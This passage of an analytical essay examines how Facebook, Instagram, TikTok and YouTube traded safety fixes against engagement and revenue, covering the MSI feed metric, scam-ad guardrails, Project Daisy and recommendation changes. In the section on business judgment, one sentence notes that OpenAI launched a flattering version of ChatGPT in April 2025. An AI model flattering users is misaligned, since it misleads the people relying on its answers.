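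A company that hides what it knows also risks legal penalties. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Meta gave up its privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline for exchanging evidence, and that plaintiffs then planned to seek sanctions. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when she approved its $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states.

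A company also takes a risk by not finding out about harm, because it can be found negligent based on what it should have known as well as what it knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being every year.

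In the made-up example, these rules would raise an ignorant company's chance of losing above 20%. If it rose above 30%, the study would be worth paying for no matter how expensive the fix was, because even a company that planned to ignore the results would expect to lose only 300 million dollars. American law probably hasn't reached that point. To prove that a company deliberately avoided learning something, plaintiffs usually need a document in which someone admits it, and a careful company won't write one.

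Béjar would require every service that many teenagers use to run his proposed quarterly survey, with the results probably published alongside the company's financial figures. No company would then stand out for having looked for harm, and outside evaluators embedded in each company could check that it had asked the right questions. Lawyers could still edit the slides that present the findings internally, but executives would see the published figures anyway.

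## Deciding when a fix costs engagement or revenue

In April 2020, one of Facebook's integrity teams showed Mark Zuckerberg a way to slow the spread of false and divisive posts. The company had already made the change for posts on a few subjects, and the team wanted to extend it. Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension, but whether he would launch it depended on its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric Facebook had been tuning its feed to raise for two years.

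### From falling comments to MSI

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and users had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal's account of the leaked documents, that some staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends, but a data scientist admitted in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

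The company settled on a new metric in November 2017 and built it in just over a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff chose the weights by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and by running experiments to estimate how much extra likes or comments encouraged people to post again. In the version for early 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face 5, a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment needed only about five different words to qualify as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

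In public, Facebook said the change was for people's well-being. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg warned that people would spend less time on Facebook, and by the end of January they were spending roughly 5% less (Fortune, 2018). Internally, staff also talked about reversing the decline in engagement. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in a training video gave both, adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

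To see how the points worked, suppose someone posts that the town should close its main street to cars. The counts below are made up.

| Response | Points each | If friends agree | If friends argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 likes: 60 | 10 likes: 10 |
| Heart or angry face | 5 | 6 reactions: 30 | 10 reactions: 50 |
| Comment of a sentence or more | 30 | 2 comments: 60 | 20 comments: 600 |
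| Total | | 150 | 660 |

The argument scores more than four times as much, although it draws only 40 responses against 68. Even if everyone arguing were a stranger, the post would still score 198. Agreement also tends to be brief. "Congratulations!" is too short to count as significant, but an objection to a traffic plan usually takes more than four words, and each person who answers it adds another 30 points. Since Facebook arranged the feed to encourage high-scoring interactions, it would tend to show the post to more people if they were likely to argue about it.

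### What happened to the metrics

In Facebook's tests in August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. In November 2019, Facebook's researchers called it "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue. Accounts of the company's documents disagree about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, while Metz reports that it rose during 2018, so the early drop may not have lasted.

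In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments, and then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and websites.

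On 1 April 2019, two researchers reported that political parties in several European countries were saying much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Some of these witnesses had self-interested reasons to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. The 80% is also the party's own estimate. But Facebook's click data and its surveys of users, who had no lost traffic to recover, supported the same conclusion.

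Facebook could correct MSI quickly when it hurt another metric the company cared about. In April 2018, about three months after launch, staff found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, Facebook was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries.

Facebook was slower to act on angry feeds. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. The integrity team later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the algorithm that boosted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

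The team then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, told colleagues after the April 2020 briefing that Zuckerberg didn't think Facebook could "go broad", and wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Later that year Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Staff had been choosing between zero and half a point, and had asked the communications department which weight would be easier to defend in public.

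On 31 August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. *Political Content in Feeds*, a running log by Stepanov and Gupta (2021), records the announcement and dates the worldwide launch to July 2022. The change covered only political content. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president responsible for ranking, explained that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

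### Facebook's defence

Zuckerberg defended MSI in an October 2021 note to staff, which GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021) reproduces. He wrote that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the service, which a company that put profit above people would hardly have done. He said the idea that Facebook pushed anger for profit was "deeply illogical" because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts.

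He has a point about the launch. Nothing in the leaked documents described here suggests that anyone designed MSI to make people angry, and Facebook did accept a loss of viewing time at first. But it did so in the hope of getting more comments and daily users, which it also valued. The note doesn't explain why the company kept the boost for reshares after its staff found the side effects.

Backstrom's defence was that people will exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. In this case the team found the problem and proposed a fix, but could not launch it. Stone, the company's spokesman, argued that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which were growing decades before Facebook. That is true, and the ranking experiments described earlier found only slight effects on hostility between parties. But users were already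 telling Facebook that their feeds had become worse, which can happen even if the feed is not the source of a country's divisions.

### A limit with no place for the harm

Stepanov's sentence implies a rule. If $c$ is the percentage by which a safety change lowers the target metric, and $m$ is the largest fall the company will accept, the rule is to launch only if

$$c \le m.$$

A rule that only limits how much a fix may lower meaningful social interactions (MSI) ignores how much harm the fix prevents. Suppose the limit is 0.5%. One fix cuts views of false posts by 30% and lowers MSI by 0.6%. Another cuts those views by 1% and lowers MSI by 0.4%. The company would reject the first and launch the second, although the first cuts views by 50 points for each point of MSI lost and the second by only 2.5. Measuring harm more accurately, with better surveys or bigger experiments, wouldn't change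 the decision because the rule doesn't take harm into account.

Some limit on losses is reasonable because small losses add up over many changes. An operator worried about the total should cap the total loss and prioritize the most effective fixes within that cap. It could also launch the strong fix at reduced strength. If the loss and the benefit shrink proportionally, running that fix at 80% strength would reduce MSI by 0.48% and views of false posts by 24%.

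Stepanov's memo is one employee's summary of a meeting, and she did not define "material". Zuckerberg probably didn't apply the rule mechanically. At a briefing that month, possibly the same meeting, staff proposed showing fewer posts from pages that built audiences by reposting content that had already gone viral. According to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, such pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but 19% of all page views. Misinformation was therefore more than seven times as common, per view, on these pages as on others.

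Staff told Zuckerberg that acting against these pages would not make people open Facebook less often or give fewer likes, though some researchers thought it might reduce MSI. After his feedback, they put the plan aside "in favor of projects that have a clearer integrity impact". So here he seems to have doubted the plan's benefit more than he worried about losing engagement. He approved several other proposals at the meeting. Stone said researchers did pursue the idea and early results showed no significant impact.

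### Why the measured task wins

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Facebook set its weights by studying how people behaved before they had any reason to chase a high score. A long comment before 2018 may well have been a decent sign that two people cared about each other's news. But a feed that ranks posts higher for having many long comments will also promote quarrels, even if nobody is trying to game it. Publishers and political parties then learn what the feed promotes and produce more of it. Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

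The surveys had also shown that people cared more about who responded to them than about the type of response, and that many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook therefore gave less weight to responses from strangers, but it still awarded 30 points to a reshare with a few words attached.

Employees respond to targets as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker divides time between $t_1$ and $t_2$ to get the most from

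$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2),$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rewards for an hour on each task and $C$ is the effort of working that many hours in total. An hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker spends all of it on whichever pays more. Say that the first task is raising comments and the second is preventing harm. If nobody can measure the prevention of harm, $\alpha_2$ is zero, and even a small bonus for comments leaves no time for prevention.

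Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure some tasks well. Their example is schoolteachers, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. Real employees care less about money than the worker in the model. Facebook's data scientists kept proposing fixes that lowered the metric the company valued most, though they presumably expected no bonus for doing so.

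Another solution in the paper is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give someone else the rest. Facebook did roughly this when it gave product managers the goal of raising interactions and set up separate integrity teams. Splitting the work is easy when one employee runs a machine and another maintains it. But an integrity team reduces harm largely by changing the ranking, which may lower the metric the company uses to judge another team.

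In that situation the paper's other suggestion is more useful. An employer can encourage a neglected task by weakening the reward for a competing task. Facebook could have given MSI less weight when judging its feed managers. It eventually made a similar change to how it ranked political content. By April 2023, according to Stepanov and Gupta, it was moving away from engagement and giving more weight to whether users said in surveys that the content was informative or worth their time.

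### Scam advertising and the 0.15% guardrail

An advertising system is a deployed optimizer that targets revenue, so the cost of a safety fix shows up directly in dollars. In November 2025, Reuters began reporting on internal Meta documents about fraudulent ads. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the articles.

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that the company showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Because Meta personalises ads, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them.

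Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. The evidence for the projection is a quoted document, and Meta confirms the estimate existed but disputes its accuracy.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of the year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious. We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

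If the 10.1% were right for that half-year, ads for scams and banned goods would have brought in about $9.1 billion, and $135 million is only 1.5% of that. The team could still remove more than 1.5% of the bad ads, because Meta sells its ad space by auction. When it blocks a scammer, the next-highest bidder often takes the space, and Meta loses only the difference between the two prices.

Meta's own targets also suggest that the team had more room than the guardrail allowed. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from such ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025. If no other advertisers had bought the space, this would have cost about 3% of revenue, twenty times the guardrail. So Meta expected to resell most of the space, or Stone is right that the limit was flexible, or both.

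Meta's threshold for banning advertisers, also in the documents, is better evidence of how it weighed its users against its advertisers. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. At exactly 95%, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business. If banning were Meta's only option, this threshold would mean that Meta considered wrongly banning one honest business as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. But Meta could also take the milder step of charging likely scammers more to win an ad auction. Stone said that tests of these higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

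Staff also compared the revenue with the likely penalties, which they expected to include fines of up to $1 billion. In November 2024 they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

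Meta had already shown it could do more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of banned ads in Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. The company then paused the team's work after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done, so the figures are better evidence that enforcement worked than of who stopped it.

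Meta argued in court in September 2026 that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Rhode Island also sued Meta a month later, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. Meta could have blocked advertisers it thought 90% likely to be frauds, even though blocking every scam is impossible.

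### The proposals to reduce division

Before the dispute over MSI, Facebook's staff spent much of 2017 and 2018 looking for ways to make the platform less divisive. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a task force called Common Ground, which suggested that moderators be able to move a heated argument into a temporary subgroup and that Facebook recommend a wider range of groups to users. The task force warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance".

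Sparing Sharing, an idea from the feed's integrity team, would have reduced the spread of posts disproportionately favoured by very active users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who did so on 15, and these very active users were much more partisan than average.

Every significant change of this kind needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies", and Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, played a central part in it. People who heard him said that he called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", and that he asked what Sparing Sharing would do to a Girl Scout troop that shared many posts to sell cookies. Kaplan said he did not recall mentioning the Girl Scouts but had worried about publishers with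 enthusiastic followers. He said the reviews were meant to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process".

Some review was reasonable, because several of the changes would have reduced the reach of conservative publishers in the United States more than that of liberal ones, and engineers shouldn't be able to do that to political speech without review. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, thought some engineers had overreacted to the 2016 election. But the Girl Scout objection depended on a question of fact, which Facebook could have answered by checking how many of its most active users were harmless enthusiasts.

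The company moved much faster on MSI, which reordered almost everyone's feed. Staff built the metric in little more than a month, though a Facebook spokeswoman said the company tried three versions on some users before launch.

The argument over Sparing Sharing reached Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to launch it with the weighting cut by 80% and asked them not to bring him something like that again, according to people briefed on the meeting. The team's leader, Carlos Gomez Uribe, left within the year.

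### Many hands and one chief executive

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. At Facebook, everyone involved could do their job properly while the feed got worse. The integrity teams were responsible for dealing with the harm, and product managers were responsible for the metric. The policy and communications departments could block a change, and they had to consider Facebook's political relations and reputation.

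A similar division of labour hampered enforcement against scams. In May 2025 Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. A colleague ruled out punishing the large agencies behind many of the accounts because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, and wanted to check first that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. Meta said that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

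This structure sends hard cases to the chief executive. Shepard recalled that when the departments could not agree, they set out the different views and "they'd be raised up to Mark". Apparently nobody below Zuckerberg had authority over all the departments involved. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, supported the work on division but lost most of the fights he took on, and after he left, the staff had no senior advocate. A chief executive has little time for each dispute and sees only those that people are willing to escalate, and Zuckerberg's remark about Sparing Sharing gave his staff good reason to escalate fewer.

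An operator could instead make one executive below the chief executive responsible for both a product's engagement and its harm. But by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this executive would neglect the harm if only engagement were measured reliably. The operator would have to measure the harm as well, or reward engagement less.

The involvement of many people helps explain why proposals arrived late and weakened. It explains less about Sparing Sharing and downstream MSI, where one person heard the case and decided. Of the five possible reasons for failing to act, these two cases best fit the fourth, in which the decision-maker had the finding and chose not to act on it.

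### Is it just business judgment?

Facebook's best general defence is that somebody had to decide which fixes to adopt. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) rejects the charge that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argues that some ideas are worth pursuing, but that others would do more damage to important things than they would prevent. Researchers can't expect the company to adopt every fix they propose.

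Fixes can harm users as well as shareholders. When Facebook sharply reduced political content after January 2021, views of news from publishers it rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, according to Social Media Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. An executive who had refused to make that change might have been protecting users as well as revenue.

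The business judgment rule also gives directors of American companies a lot of freedom. Courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information. But the rule mainly protects directors from their own shareholders. It doesn't entitle a company to harm its users or anyone else just because avoiding the harm would be expensive.

A decision is a judgment, though, only if somebody has compared the two sides. Zuckerberg may have done so in April 2020. He could reasonably have thought that the harm was uncertain and that people valued the conversations they would lose. But if Stepanov summarised his position accurately, a material fall in MSI was enough to stop the fix however much good it did, and that is a poor way to judge any trade-off. OpenAI similarly trusted its numbers in April 2025, when it launched a flattering version of ChatGPT despite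 some testers' unease.

The defence is much weaker for scam ads. Users may lose something when a fix reduces comments on Facebook, but when Meta blocks a scam, part of the revenue it loses is money that a fraudster expected to recover from victims, with a profit. If the estimate of $7 billion a year from "higher risk" ads is roughly right, and the advertisers were making money, victims lost more than Meta earned, even counting only money, but Meta didn't have to cover their losses.

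Checking the identity of every advertiser is a harder case. Meta's staff estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and that blocking unverified advertisers' ads would reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 levels. Some of those ads would have come from honest businesses that never completed the check. In Meta's tests where governments required verification, scam ads immediately fell by at most 29%. The company argues that other measures do more, and a sensible executive could agree. But some of the $8 billion is income from fraud, and Meta shouldn't count losing that as a cost.

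In his 2021 note, Zuckerberg wrote that private companies should not make all such decisions alone, and that an elected Congress was the right body to weigh one social good against another. By 2024, according to documents reported by Reuters, Meta's policy was to resist mandatory verification of advertisers until lawmakers left it no choice. Stone disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

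An operator that wants to defend rejecting a fix as a business judgment could write down, before it sees any particular fix, how much engagement or revenue it would give up for a given reduction in harm. Staff could then argue about the figure, and nobody could reject a fix merely because it would reduce engagement or revenue. The operator's lawyers would probably object, since a plaintiff could read the figure to a jury.

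## Carrying out a fix and checking that it worked

In early 2020 Instagram planned to stop showing people how many likes other users' posts had received. It launched the change more than a year later, as a setting that almost nobody switched on. A company can test and announce a fix, release it in a form that removes most of its effect, and still truthfully say that the fix exists.

### Project Daisy

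The change, code-named Project Daisy, hid a post's like count from everyone except its author. Instagram hoped teenagers would feel less anxious about posting and compare themselves less with others. According to the internal papers in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, it also hoped to show that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation. Instagram was already expanding the test in July 2019, as Ortutay (2019) reported in *Instagram Is Testing a Change That Could Benefit Your Mental Health*.

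| Instagram metric | Change with Daisy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 |
| Time in the app, all users | −0.29% | ±0.24 |
| Time in the app, teenagers | −0.19% | ±0.49 |
| Comments, teenagers | −2.7% | ±1.0 |

The revenue loss was just larger than its margin of error, so it could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Instagram showed about as many ads as before, but people clicked on fewer of them. Teenagers wrote fewer comments but spent about as long in the app.

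Instagram also surveyed about 2,700 younger users in each group. After seven weeks, users with Daisy scored 2.44 on how often they compared their likes with other people's, and users without it scored 2.64, a gap of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. The gap had been slightly smaller after three weeks, so the effect was not wearing off. Part of the effect is almost automatic, because people can't easily compare numbers they can't see. The two groups gave nearly identical answers when asked how good they had felt while looking at their feeds.

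The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, citing the enthusiasm of policymakers, the press and academics, but called the decision "a judgment call". They recommended dropping it on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* criticises the second recommendation because teenagers' results were similar on both platforms, and suggests that Facebook gave teenagers little weight because they were only about 5% of its users. But in the survey figures in the paper's own appendix, younger Facebook users who had Daisy rated the idea lower for themselves (2.94) than those who didn't have it (3.20).

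Instagram planned to launch Daisy from 3 March 2020 but did not launch it then. In a later document, staff considered either launching it after more research and adjustments, or blocking it because it had missed revenue and other commercial targets.

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) quotes more of the internal discussion in its lawsuit against Meta. Researchers recommended Daisy again in October 2020, but the company considered it "extremely low on the long list of problems we need to solve" and cut the team's funding late that year. The state alleges that Meta rejected Daisy to protect revenue and time spent. The test results make this plausible, but the flat well-being scores also gave Meta a legitimate reason to hesitate. One employee thought Daisy could improve well-being for "almost everyone", which the surveys don't support.

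In May 2021 Instagram launched Daisy as an option, switched off by default.

### Why the default mattered

In October 2020 a Meta employee predicted that "the vast majority" of users would not change the setting. Massachusetts quotes figures the company had by August 2021, which show that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn hiding on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

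Changing the default would have given Daisy to almost 50 times as many people. If it worked equally well for everyone who had it, the average reduction in comparing likes would have been 0.07 points with Daisy on by default and about 0.001 points with it off by default. People who seek out the setting may benefit more than others, but they would have to benefit almost 50 times as much for the average reduction to be the same.

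The default changes the cost in the same way. If Daisy would reduce revenue by 1% when everyone has it, the loss shrinks to 0.35% when 35% of people have it, and to less than 0.01% when 0.72% do. An option that is off by default therefore appeals to a company that wants credit for a fix without paying much for it.

There is also a good case for letting users choose. Mosseri said some people found hidden counts helpful while others wanted to see what was popular, according to Fortune (2021). The surveys support him, since people with Daisy found it harder to tell which posts were popular. If only 35% leave counts hidden, the other 65% have turned them back on, so a version of Daisy that nobody could switch off would have annoyed a lot of people.

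But this only justifies offering a setting, since users have the same choice whichever default Instagram picks. Instagram could have hidden the counts by default and let anyone restore them, or hidden them by default only for teenagers, as Meta agreed to do in a 2026 settlement described by the privacy group EPIC. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, the artist and critic Ben Grosser also objects that Instagram left every other number visible, so people who hide likes can still compare comments, views and followers.

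### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

A fix can be on by default and still do very little. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, but it was only a prompt that users could easily bypass or disable.

In TikTok's experiment, teenagers spent an average of about 108.5 minutes a day in the app without the time-limit prompt and about 107 with it, still 47 minutes above the nominal 60-minute limit. The result became public because Kentucky, which sued the company in October 2024, redacted its complaint so poorly that reporters could recover the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reviewed those passages for *States probed TikTok for years* before a judge sealed the whole complaint.

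Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was time spent. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected the company's "core metrics". If so, TikTok would have reconsidered the feature if it had cut use by 11 minutes a day, but it set no minimum reduction and left the feature alone when it cut use by a minute and a half.

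TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He listed the default time limits among the safety features TikTok had launched voluntarily. The company might also argue that a prompt is meant to inform teenagers, who can then decide for themselves. That would be a reasonable aim, but TikTok would have to measure it by whether teenagers felt more in control of their time, rather than by the amount of favourable press coverage.

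Meta had similar trouble with the time-management tools it launched in 2018. Massachusetts quotes employees acknowledging that few people used the "Time Spent" dashboard and that the company had not explained it to users in the app or improved it since launch.

### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Before the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook switched on temporary restrictions that staff called "break the glass" measures. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) describes several of them. Facebook tried to stop recommending political groups, and it limited each member to 100 group invitations a day. It showed people fewer posts that its software rated as likely to incite violence. It slowed the spread of political posts through long chains of reshares, and it classed the United States as a "high risk location" so that it could delete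 harmful posts more aggressively. These measures later complicated the experiment with chronological feeds.

Election night passed without the unrest or foreign interference that Facebook had feared. But supporters of Donald Trump, who falsely claimed to have won, were already gathering in a Facebook group called Stop the Steal. When Facebook banned it on 5 November, it had more than 360,000 members, and tens of thousands were joining every hour. Many members then moved to similar groups. Facebook cut the invitation limit to 30 a day, but the groups kept growing. Just 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

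Facebook nevertheless began switching other measures off. It relaxed the one that hid posts likely to break its rules on violence and hate. According to an internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), it rolled back as many as 22 measures at some point after the election. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* lists a freeze on comments in some groups and a block on renaming groups to cast doubt on the result among them. ProPublica reports that Facebook also broke up two teams that had been watching for trouble, a task force on political groups shortly after the vote and its civic integrity team in early December.

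On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying the presidential election result. Facebook users were reporting posts for inciting violence about seven times as often as in the previous week. Managers approved additional restrictions at emergency meetings later that day, according to Fortune (2021), and the company hurried to restore many of the restrictions it had removed.

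An internal task force reviewed what had happened and concluded that enforcement had been "piecemeal", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Facebook had judged groups and posts one at a time and so missed the harm done by the whole network. Its rules were designed to catch fake accounts, but most people in the network were using their real names. The task force also admitted that it had been hard at the time to tell a coordinated campaign from frightened people expressing themselves.

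In a passage of this review quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, the task force discussed the growth of "election delegitimizing movements" on Facebook and wrote that these movements helped incite the attack on the Capitol. This is a serious admission that Facebook failed to contain them. Michigan Public reports that Facebook acknowledged in the review that it "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection" itself, which goes further than this passage does.

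Stone, Facebook's spokesman, said it was wrong to blame the attack on the removal of these measures. He said the ones Facebook still needed stayed in place well into February, and that responsibility lay with the attackers and those who encouraged them. He also defended using limits on reshares sparingly, because they slowed harmless posts as much as harmful ones. He was right that this was a drawback, but the estimated benefit was large. The data scientist who proposed limiting deep reshares in April 2019 had estimated that it would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half.

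Nobody knows whether keeping every measure would have made a difference on 6 January. Stop the Steal had grown quickly while the invitation limits were in place, and its organisers had other ways to communicate. Facebook's decision to remove measures still looks poor given what it knew in November. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) describes a strategy designed to last until the new president took office. The date of the certification was already set, and almost all the fastest-growing groups were disputing the result. Facebook could have made the removal of each measure depend on user reports, for instance by waiting until reports of incitement had stayed near their normal level for a month.

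### YouTube's long pursuit of watch time

YouTube made a more lasting change, though it took years to agree to it. Its recommendations used to favour videos that got many views. In March 2012 it switched to watch time, the minutes people spent watching, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, later explained that watch time better indicated whether a viewer had enjoyed a video, The Drum (2017) reports. It is harder for a misleading title to keep someone watching for ten minutes than to get them to click.

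YouTube was willing to accept a much bigger fall in a metric than the 1% of revenue at stake in Project Daisy, because it thought the metric was bad. It then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. At a trial in February 2026, a YouTube executive defended the goal as a measure of value to users, according to Dinzeo (2026). But people may also watch a false video about vaccines to the end, and that time counts towards the goal too.

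YouTube employees had noticed the troubling videos. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation carried by the Daily Herald, draws on interviews with more than 20 current and recent staff. One employee had wanted to track the popularity of such videos in a spreadsheet. Another grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that it rivalled music, sports and gaming for engagement. Before leaving Google, YouTube's owner, in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed keeping videos that came close to breaking the rules on the site but out of recommendations. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down.

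Many of Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously. YouTube denied putting engagement above everything else, and said its recommendations had used viewer satisfaction surveys and a measure of "responsibility" since 2017. But Zunger spoke on the record, and his account is easier to believe because YouTube eventually adopted much the same idea.

### The January 2019 change

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming that the earth is flat. It said this would affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos would stay up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

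To find these videos, YouTube asks outside evaluators to judge a sample. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors evaluate some medical claims. YouTube then trains software on the evaluators' answers to look for similar videos. It first applied the change to a small set of videos in the United States and later extended it to other countries.

In June, Google (2019) reported that US views of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, after more than 30 related changes during the year, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in watch time. The 70% figure covers only recommendations to people not subscribed to the channel, and compares four weeks in September and October with January.

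YouTube was grading its own work, using its own definition of "borderline". Two groups of researchers tested the change from outside.

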